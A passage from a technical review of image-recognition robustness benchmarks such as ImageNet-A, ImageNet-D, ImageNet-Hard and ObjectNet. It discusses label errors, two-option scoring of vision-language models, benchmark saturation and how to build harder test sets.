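| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | 88.77% | 71.96% | 16.8 points | 77.5% | 43.9% | 33.6 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 89.08% | 71.95% | 17.1 points | 78.2% | 43.9% | 34.3 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B (2024) | 86.83% | 72.90% | 13.9 points | 73.7% | 45.8% | 27.9 points |
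| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B (2024) | 85.83% | 64.76% | 21.1 points | 71.7% | 29.5% | 42.1 points |

The corrected ImageNet scores are based on the assumption that the researchers also used the two-option question for ImageNet, though neither the paper nor its appendix states this. The assumption is plausible because LLaVA-1.5 could hardly have reached 89% without a short list of options. In the Stanford-led study, the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.3% on ImageNet when it answered in free text.

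Without the correction, MiniGPT-4 seems to recognise nearly three quarters of the images, compared with 22% for CLIP ViT-B/16. The correction lowers MiniGPT-4's figure to about 44%, which is still not comparable with CLIP's because CLIP had to choose from many more classes. Giving CLIP ViT-B/16 the same two names would make the comparison fair. The surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, would score close to zero on that test, because the second name is by design a wrong class that it ranked above the correct one.

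The correction also assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or picks between the two options at random. LLaVA does not fit this assumption, because it scored 40.5% on the texture images and 36.3% on the material images, too far below 50% to be chance. One explanation is that LLaVA makes some of CLIP's mistakes, because it uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. But LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of that encoder, which was one of ImageNet-D's surrogates, and still scored about 67% on both groups.

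A model may also tend to choose the name in a particular position. The paper gives the question with the correct class first and does not mention shuffling the two names. If the order never changed, a model that tended to choose the first name would score too high, and one that tended to choose the second would score too low. Rerunning the test with the names reversed would show how much the order matters.

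Zhang and colleagues also point out that LLaVA-NeXT beats LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, but scores lower on ImageNet-D. They take this as evidence that ImageNet-D measures something different from MMMU. The lower score belongs to the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT, which is the one in the main paper. The 13B version, reported in the appendix, has the same language model as LLaVA-1.5 and scores about one point higher than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D. The 34B version's lower score may therefore come from its language model, or from how that model handles a two-option question.

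LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 scored even lower, at 41.43% and 65.22%, on the paper's control set of ordinary ImageNet photographs, which were chosen because the surrogates failed on them. Two-option questions are especially sensitive to bad labels here. If a photograph is mislabeled, CLIP's preferred "wrong" class may well be the object in the picture, and a model that correctly chooses it is marked wrong.

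Guessing also affects the results on unusual poses, because Ollikka and colleagues offered a choice of two labels too. The same correction lowers GPT-4o's score on rotated objects from 84.8% to 69.6%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's only from 97.7% to 95.4%. People with unlimited time stay near 98%.

### OOD-CV as questions, and GPT-4V on shifted images

In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) used a template to turn OOD-CV's photographs into 1,400 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?", and 2,844 counting questions, such as "How many cars are there in the image?" Most of the 20 open models they tested scored over 95% on the yes-or-no questions. Tu and colleagues concluded that these models are good at understanding unusual images.

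The yes-or-no scores cannot support this conclusion, because the correct answer was always "yes". A model could score 100% by answering "yes" without the picture, and PandaGPT, an open model from 2023, did score 100%. A second version of the question added that someone had removed the object, so the correct answer was always "no". PandaGPT's score fell to 2.1%, and the score of Fuyu, another 2023 model, fell from 98.4% to 2.0%. Tu and colleagues noticed that these two models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question.

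Qwen-VL-Chat, also from 2023, scored 95.8% on the first version and 98.6% on the second, so it was not just repeating one word. But a model can work out both answers from the wording alone, since an object that someone has removed is no longer there. Testing recognition would require asking about objects not in the photograph, such as a train in a picture of a car.

The counting questions are better in this respect, because 31.6% of them have the answer zero. A model that always answers "0" would therefore score 31.6%, and several models did no better. Fuyu scored 30.7% and PandaGPT 30.9%, while Qwen-VL-Chat led the open models with 65.6%. However, counting is a different skill from naming an object, since a model can recognise every bicycle in a photograph and still miscount them.

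GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 100% on the yes-or-no questions and 71.2% on counting. It answered only about 100 selected questions per task that four versions of InstructBLIP had all got wrong, and human annotators judged its replies. Its scores therefore shouldn't be ranked with those of the open models, although the paper lists them together.

*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4V with CLIP, LLaVA and Gemini on 13 datasets of natural, medical and molecular images. The prompt listed the possible classes and asked for an answer, a confidence score and a reason. PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, has only seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The list fits easily into a prompt, but classes this different test little beyond basic recognition. LAION-C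 also used a short list in 2025, when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose among its 16 broad classes.

Because OpenAI limited daily requests, the researchers tested GPT-4V on random samples of about 180 and 1,800 images per dataset. These samples can be used to estimate average accuracy, but with 180 images and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of sampling error is about six points either way. The researchers also added 180 images per dataset on which CLIP did badly, which show whether GPT-4V can correctly classify images that CLIP gets wrong.

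### What a sound adaptation has to fix

Every model in a comparison, including CLIP-type models, should choose from the same options. The full class list is best when it fits into the prompt. In 2024, ImageNet's list took more than 10,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), and some open models could handle only about 4,000. If a shorter list is necessary, the wrong options should be classes that models often confuse with the correct one, but not names of other objects in the picture. Shuffling the options prevents a model's preference for one position from affecting the score.

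Researchers also need to choose the rule for interpreting answers before they calculate scores, and to publish the raw replies so that others can try a different rule. Asking for a class number prevents most stray answers but can lower scores. On the 625 photographs, Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.56% when it returned class names and 7.68% when it returned numbers. Qwen3-VL fell from 64.16% to 48.00%, and GPT-4o from 74.24% to 70.24%. The models may have recognised many of the objects but failed to find the matching number in a long list.

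Sending several pictures in one request saves money but can lower a model's accuracy. In the same study, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.56% with one picture per request to 34.88% with five and 27.20% with ten, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL hardly changed.

The order of the pictures affected those two models much more. On 6,250 photographs, GPT-4o scored 75.78% when each request mixed classes at random and 86.03% when all the pictures in a request had the same label. Qwen3-VL rose from 63.47% to 76.96%. The models often gave every picture in a same-class request the same answer, so one easy picture could supply the label for the difficult ones. A researcher who stores images in one folder per class and sends them in order could produce this gain by accident.

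About 6% of GPT-4o's stray answers, covering roughly 100 of the 31,250 photographs, were refusals such as "I don't know". Embedding matching would still assign each refusal to a class, and a few would be correct by luck. Refusals should count as wrong for top-1 accuracy, but they also need a separate count to distinguish them from confident wrong answers. This matters more when objects are heavily distorted or partly hidden, because "I don't know" may then be the most sensible reply.

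Contamination is harder to prevent, because the developers of models such as GPT-4V and GPT-4o do not publish their training data. Han and colleagues tried to avoid it by adding noise to images on which GPT-4V did well, or by changing their style. The altered files were new, though noisy and restyled pictures are common on the web. They also published their test cases, so later models may have trained on them. Kisel and colleagues kept their new ImageNet labels private during the study, so models could not memorise the corrected answers. But the photographs had been public for years, and only pictures taken after a model's training ended are certain to be absent from its training data.

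## How quickly the sets lost their difficulty, up to late 2026

Scores on a public test set tend to rise because its images stay the same while models improve and training collections grow. In 2019, a network that was not used to select ImageNet-A's images scored about 2% on the set. By 2026, a foundation vision model had scored 90%. A set can still be useful at that score if its labels are good and models still differ on it, but many wrong labels can make a set useless at a much lower score.

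### Three tests of saturation

The most direct test compares the best score with the label ceiling. A model at 90% has ten points left to gain if every label is right, but only four if the ceiling is 94%. A model can also pass the ceiling by reproducing wrong labels, as EVA-02 does on ImageNet, so a score near the ceiling doesn't prove that the model recognises nearly everything.

Another test is whether the leading models' scores differ by more than chance. A model's score would change a little if researchers had collected different images of the same kind. With n independent images and an accuracy of p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). ImageNet-D has 4,835 images, so for a model at 90% this is √(0.9 × 0.1/4,835), or about 0.43 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or 0.61 points. Their scores therefore need to differ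 by about 1.96 × 0.61, or 1.2 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. Models tested on the same images usually share many mistakes, and only images that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. Those images would make up 18% of the set if the mistakes were unrelated. If they make up only 5%, a difference of about 0.6 points is enough. Calculating their share requires each model's result on every image, which a table of scores does not contain.

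The last test compares the best model with people who did the same task. It works only where someone has measured human accuracy properly, and nobody has measured how well people name the objects in ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet-D or OOD-CV.

### Scores at release and since

Most of the later scores come from two papers that tested several recent models side by side. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, introduced a foundation vision model that learns from images without captions. They kept each model they compared fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features with ImageNet's training images. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, tested smaller models zero-shot. Both papers cover the CLIP-type models SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. For ImageNet-Hard, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, scored 103 public classifiers on 5,464 of the images taken from ImageNet, about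 half of the set.

The early score comes from a strong model that was not used to select the images, except in rows that name ResNet-50, which serves as a standard reference. Researchers may have tested newer models on the sets with empty cells.

| Test set | Released | Early score | Best later score | Model and date of report | Same protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | about 2% (DenseNet-121) | 90.2% | Perception Encoder L, September 2026 | No, zero-shot |
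| ObjectNet | 2019 | 36.2% (ResNet-50) | 80.2% | Perception Encoder G, August 2025 | No, linear classifier |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | SigLIP 2, September 2026 | No, zero-shot |
| OOD-CV | 2021 | 74% (ResNet-50) | 85.2% | NOVUM, 2023 | No, different training |
| ImageNet-V | 2022 | 49.9% (MAE ViT-H) | | | |
| ImageNet-V+ | 2023 | 29.4% (MAE ViT-H) | | | |
| ImageNet-Hard | 2023 | 39.0% (EfficientNet-L2) | 62.5% | Best of 103 models, November 2026 | No, ImageNet half only |
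| ImageNet-D | 2024 | 22.0% (CLIP ResNet-101) | | | |
| LAION-C | 2025 | 67.5% (EVA-G) | | | |

No later score used the original protocol, so the increases are approximate. Perception Encoder's scores show how much the protocol can matter. Its largest version scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A and 92.2% on ImageNet-R with a linear classifier, while a smaller version scored higher zero-shot, at 90.2% and 95.3%. Radford and colleagues had found the same pattern with CLIP.

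The older sets lost most of their difficulty in one step. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from about 2% to 85% within two years and has gained only about five points since. CLIP had already reached 72% on ObjectNet in 2021, and accuracy rose another eight points over the next four years. Web-scale training also produced most of the gain on ImageNet-R. How long a set stays difficult therefore seems to depend less on its age than on whether a new training method works well on it.

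### Applying the tests

ImageNet-A is close to saturation by two of the tests. Perception Encoder has matched human accuracy, which the dataset's makers put at about 90%. It is also near the ceiling set by label errors. An earlier estimate that 5.8% of the labels are bad implied a ceiling of 94.2%. Guo had one person check 200 images without seeing any model's answers. That person could decide on 140 of them and judged 10% of those labels wrong, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%, which puts the ceiling between 84% and 95%.

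ImageNet-A still separates strong models, though it can no longer show much progress by the best one. With 7,500 images, two models scoring near 90% need to differ by about one point to be reliably told apart. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, Perception Encoder beat SigLIP 2 by only 0.2 points on ordinary ImageNet but by 4.4 on ImageNet-A. The zero-shot scores in Huang and colleagues' table range from 79.9% to 90.2%.

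ImageNet-R has less room left to separate strong models. SigLIP 2 scores 95.8%, less than three points below the estimated ceiling of 98.5%. Its zero-shot lead over Perception Encoder is 0.47 points, just above the 0.35 needed to tell two models apart with 30,000 images. With a linear classifier, the largest versions of the two models tie at 92.2%.

ObjectNet has the most room for improvement, with its best score 17 points below the estimated ceiling of 97.7%. Perception Encoder's 1.2-point lead over DINOv3 is above the threshold of about 0.8 points, so the difference is probably real. DINOv3's 0.4-point lead over SigLIP 2 could be due to chance.

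On ordinary ImageNet, a difference between models can exceed sampling error and still mislead. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot models on all the validation images and on the roughly 73% whose labels annotators agreed on. SigLIP 2 beat a large OpenCLIP model by 0.57 points on the full set, but OpenCLIP led by 0.36 on the cleaner one. Sampling error can explain differences of up to roughly 0.4 points on either set, so it can't fully explain SigLIP 2's lead, yet that lead disappears on the cleaner set. Adding more images with the same labelling faults would not have revealed this.

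A small spread can also occur on an unsaturated set that is too hard for the models tested. Zhang and colleagues tested three CLIP models on ImageNet-D, and all scored within 0.4 points of 22%. A gap of about 1.7 points would have been needed to tell them apart. On ImageNet-Hard, Taesiri and colleagues recorded scores between 0.6% and 1.2% for several OpenCLIP networks trained on 12 to 15 million image-text pairs. These scores were too low to show much about which networks were better.

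The best model beat humans on LAION-C from the start, but fine-tuning on the distortions showed that ordinary models could still gain at least 20 points. In the study that introduced images of objects in unusual poses, Gemini 1.5 Flash also came close to matching people.

### ImageNet-Hard with corrected labels

Guo matched the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard to ReImageNet, the complete relabelling of the validation set, and found that 32% had no correct label among the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. This implies an accuracy ceiling of 68% for these photographs, which make up half of ImageNet-Hard. The benchmark's makers had estimated that 14.7% of its labels were bad, which implied a ceiling of 85.3% for the whole set.

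For the other half, mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, one person checked 200 images and rejected 41% of the labels they could judge. Across both halves, about 36% of the labels would then be bad. If this is right, bad labels could explain up to 36 of the 61 points that EfficientNet-L2 lost at release, rather than up to 15 based on the makers' figure. The estimate for the second half is uncertain because it relies on one person, who marked 57 of the 200 images as unclear. Some of the rejected ObjectNet labels may also be correct, because the photographers knew what they were photographing even when a viewer cannot tell.

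Part of the 62.5% scored by the best of the 103 models is credit for naming objects that are not in the photographs, so the model may not be as close to the 68% ceiling as it seems. Guo rescored it on the 4,767 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. It scored 65.3%, compared with 64.3% under the original labels on the same photographs. About a quarter of its former errors were now counted as correct, and 13% of its formerly correct answers were counted as errors.

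The model still fails on more than a third of these photographs after correction, so many of them remain hard even though the original labels can no longer measure much further progress. Future evaluations should report both scores. The same model scores 70.5% on the full half when the new labels are added without removing the wrong ones, but that figure overstates how much it recognises.

The increase from 39.0% to 62.5% is also uncertain because the earlier figure covers the whole set, including thousands of sketches, while the later one covers only images from ImageNet. EfficientNet-L2 may have scored well above 39% on the ImageNet half in 2023. Testing it on the same 5,464 images would show how much of the 23-point rise is real improvement.

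### Why scores rise

Better recognition is one possible reason the sets lost their difficulty, and ObjectNet provides the best evidence for it. Its photographs were not selected based on any model's mistakes, so later models cannot score higher just by making different mistakes from a model used for selection. Removing the images most similar to ObjectNet's from CLIP's training data also barely changed CLIP's ObjectNet score. DINOv3 scored 79.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 66.4% for its predecessor DINOv2, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 87.3% to 88.4%. Neither model was trained on captions, so they could not have learned the answers from text accompanying web images.

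For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues enlarged the model to seven billion parameters and changed both the training method and the data used for DINOv2. The new model may have trained on more photographs of cluttered homes, which would help with ObjectNet even without captions. Its 12.6-point gain shows that it handles such photographs better than DINOv2, but not which change was responsible.

Training on similar images is the best-supported explanation for why sketches and other renditions became easier for models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on them by replacing 13 million natural training images with drawings and similar pictures. Li and colleagues, who made LAION-C, cite research showing the same problem with ImageNet-C, where popular augmentation methods did well only because they resembled the test's corruptions. The most direct evidence is LAION-C's own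 fine-tuning test, in which the model's average rose by about 30 points after training on the six distortions.

It is hard to know what the newest models have trained on, partly because one model can learn from another. Huang and colleagues trained IronViT on fewer than 100 million curated images, compared with the billions of image-text pairs used for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. But IronViT learned by imitating three existing models, including DINOv3 and the largest Perception Encoder. If those models had become familiar with pictures like ImageNet-A's, IronViT could have picked up some of that familiarity, and a search of its own training images would not reveal it.

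In the same paper, Huang and colleagues steered their collection towards chosen subjects, such as documents and science. They took example images from these areas and wrote text descriptions of them, then searched an outside collection and added about 1.5 million images that resembled both. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in training data, but if the examples came from the same sources as a test set, it would also make the test more familiar to the model without copying any test images.

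The remaining reason scores rose is that later models differed from the surrogate models. An OpenCLIP model that differed from ImageNet-Hard's surrogate only in its training data scored more than four times as high, so a later model would have beaten the surrogate even if recognition had not improved.

Guo's comparison of model types supports the same conclusion. Guo predicted each model's score on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half from the general relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on harder sets. The 22 zero-shot models scored an average of 12.5 points below their predictions, or 8.4 points below with corrected labels, so bad labels explain about a third of the shortfall. The use of a CLIP model as surrogate could explain much of the rest, but so could the other models' training on ImageNet's labels.

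The rise in accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2% to 90% probably has all of these causes. The surrogates were two versions of an old network, the photographs came from popular websites, and newer models also do better on sets built without a surrogate. No experiment has separated these effects. Doing so would require training a model on data that excludes ImageNet-A's photographs and close lookalikes, then testing it on both ImageNet-A and a similar set selected with other surrogates.

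### Old scores on rarely used sets

The low figures for ImageNet-V, ImageNet-V+ and ImageNet-D all come from the papers that introduced them, so they show only how hard the sets were for models available then, some of which were already old. The CLIP models in ImageNet-D's release table date from 2021, three years before the set. Newer models such as Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 might score 30% or 80% on ImageNet-D, and we can't tell which from the old score of 22%. ImageNet-A also looked almost unsolved in 2019, and it took later tests to show that models had improved on it.

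How quickly the viewpoint sets lost their difficulty is especially uncertain because their release tables include no CLIP-type model. OOD-CV has a later score, NOVUM's 85.2%, but that model was designed for the kind of objects in the set, and its score is not evidence about web-scale pretraining.

LAION-C is the most recent set and has had the least time to attract new results. *Back to Source* (2026) applied LAION-C's distortions to other image collections to study models that adapt while being tested. It used LAION-C's public code, with a pool of 5,000 ImageNet photographs for the mosaics and stickers. Its results don't show how foundation vision models now score on LAION-C's original 131,040 images.

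Testing the newest models on all of these sets would take little effort compared with building another one. The most useful comparison would also rerun the original baseline models with the same code as the new ones, so that readers don't mistake differences in class names or image preparation for progress.

### Why papers still use the older sets

In 2026, other work besides IronViT still reported results on the older sets as standard tests. *CLIMP* (2026) used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, among others, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) used ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch to support its claim of record robustness. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) used all four of these sets.

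These sets are still hard for smaller models. *CLIMP* tested Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, on about 12 million image-text pairs. Its best version averaged 35.2% over five sets, two points above the best transformer in the comparison. Models at that level have plenty of room to improve, regardless of how well Perception Encoder does.

A researcher may also want to measure the effect of a change rather than set a record. Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers on just 1,500 ImageNet images, encouraging them to rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as a bird's beak and wings, and compared each classifier before and after. For this purpose, a set only needs enough images that the original classifier gets wrong. The older sets also use ImageNet's classes, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier can be tested on them without modification, and scores for ten or more earlier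 methods may already be published.

These are good reasons, but researchers can also keep using a faulty set because it is familiar. *CLIMP* calls its ImageNet-O result its most striking. ImageNet-O is supposed to contain only objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to test whether a model notices unfamiliar objects. Guo cites a 2023 inspection that found an object from the known classes in 20% of the set's images. A model that confidently and correctly recognises one of those objects scores lower for it.

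*Xray-Visual Models*, a paper on models trained on social media data, reports that record scores on public benchmarks did not consistently bring improvements on internal evaluations. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the internal tests are private, but it gives developers a practical reason to test on images from their intended use.

### Keeping tests hard

The obvious way to renew a set is to repeat the selection with newer models and keep what they get wrong. Guo measured what this does to the labels. The share of bad labels among the selected images is

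π × c / f,

where π is the share of bad labels in the whole pool, c is the share of all badly labelled images that pass the selection, and f is the share of all images that pass. In ImageNet's validation set, π is 11.1%. When Guo kept only the images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong, f was 3.8% and c was about 21%. The result is 11.1% × 21/3.8, or 61% bad labels. Fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images passed.

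Across hundreds of selection rules, Guo found that the number of selected images with bad labels was roughly proportional to the total number selected raised to the power 0.53. Halving the number of selected images therefore multiplies the share of bad labels by about 1.4. On this curve, a rule that keeps 10% of ImageNet's validation images yields about 43% bad labels, and one that keeps 5% yields about 59%. ImageNet-D's rule, applied to the same photographs, kept 10.8% of them, and 41.4% of those had bad labels. These figures don't directly measure label errors in ImageNet-D itself, because its images were generated and people checked them after the selection.

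The curve is less reliable elsewhere. It predicted that 46% of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers failed would have bad labels, but the measured share was 67%. It greatly overestimated the errors for ImageNet-A's rule, which let the model choose among only 200 classes.

Human checking can remove the bad labels, but it can also make a set easier. The released ImageNet-A, whose makers picked clear images by hand, has about the same share of bad labels as ImageNet in Guo's sample. Guo also checked a renewed set made from ImageNet. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified each of its 5,735 images, and 444 of these showed only the labelled class according to both of two independent relabellings. Thirty-six other models averaged 44% accuracy on the 444 images, compared with 22% on all 5,735, so the checked images were easier but still hard.

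A set of 444 images is too small to rank similar models. At 44% accuracy, two models would need to differ by about 6.5 points to be reliably told apart. If the same share of photographs qualified, building a set of 5,000 such images would require carefully relabelling more than half a million. Accepting images with several labelled objects would make the set easier to build, but models could then score by naming only the easiest object.

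Guo suggests that makers without such a pool could have two multimodal language models check a sample, after measuring how well the models judge images of the same kind. The measurement is essential because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together caught about two thirds of the bad labels in a selection of hard ImageNet photographs, but only one of the 14 that the human checker had found in ImageNet-A.

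Another approach is to limit access. ObjectNet's licence forbids fine-tuning on its images, and Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. The ReImageNet team gave out its labels only through a controlled release. These measures make models less likely to learn the answers, but anyone can still train on ImageNet's photographs, and anyone with LAION-C's code can make millions of similar distortions. Researchers could measure how much secrecy helps by building two matched sets from new photographs, publishing only one, and comparing how much later models improve on each.
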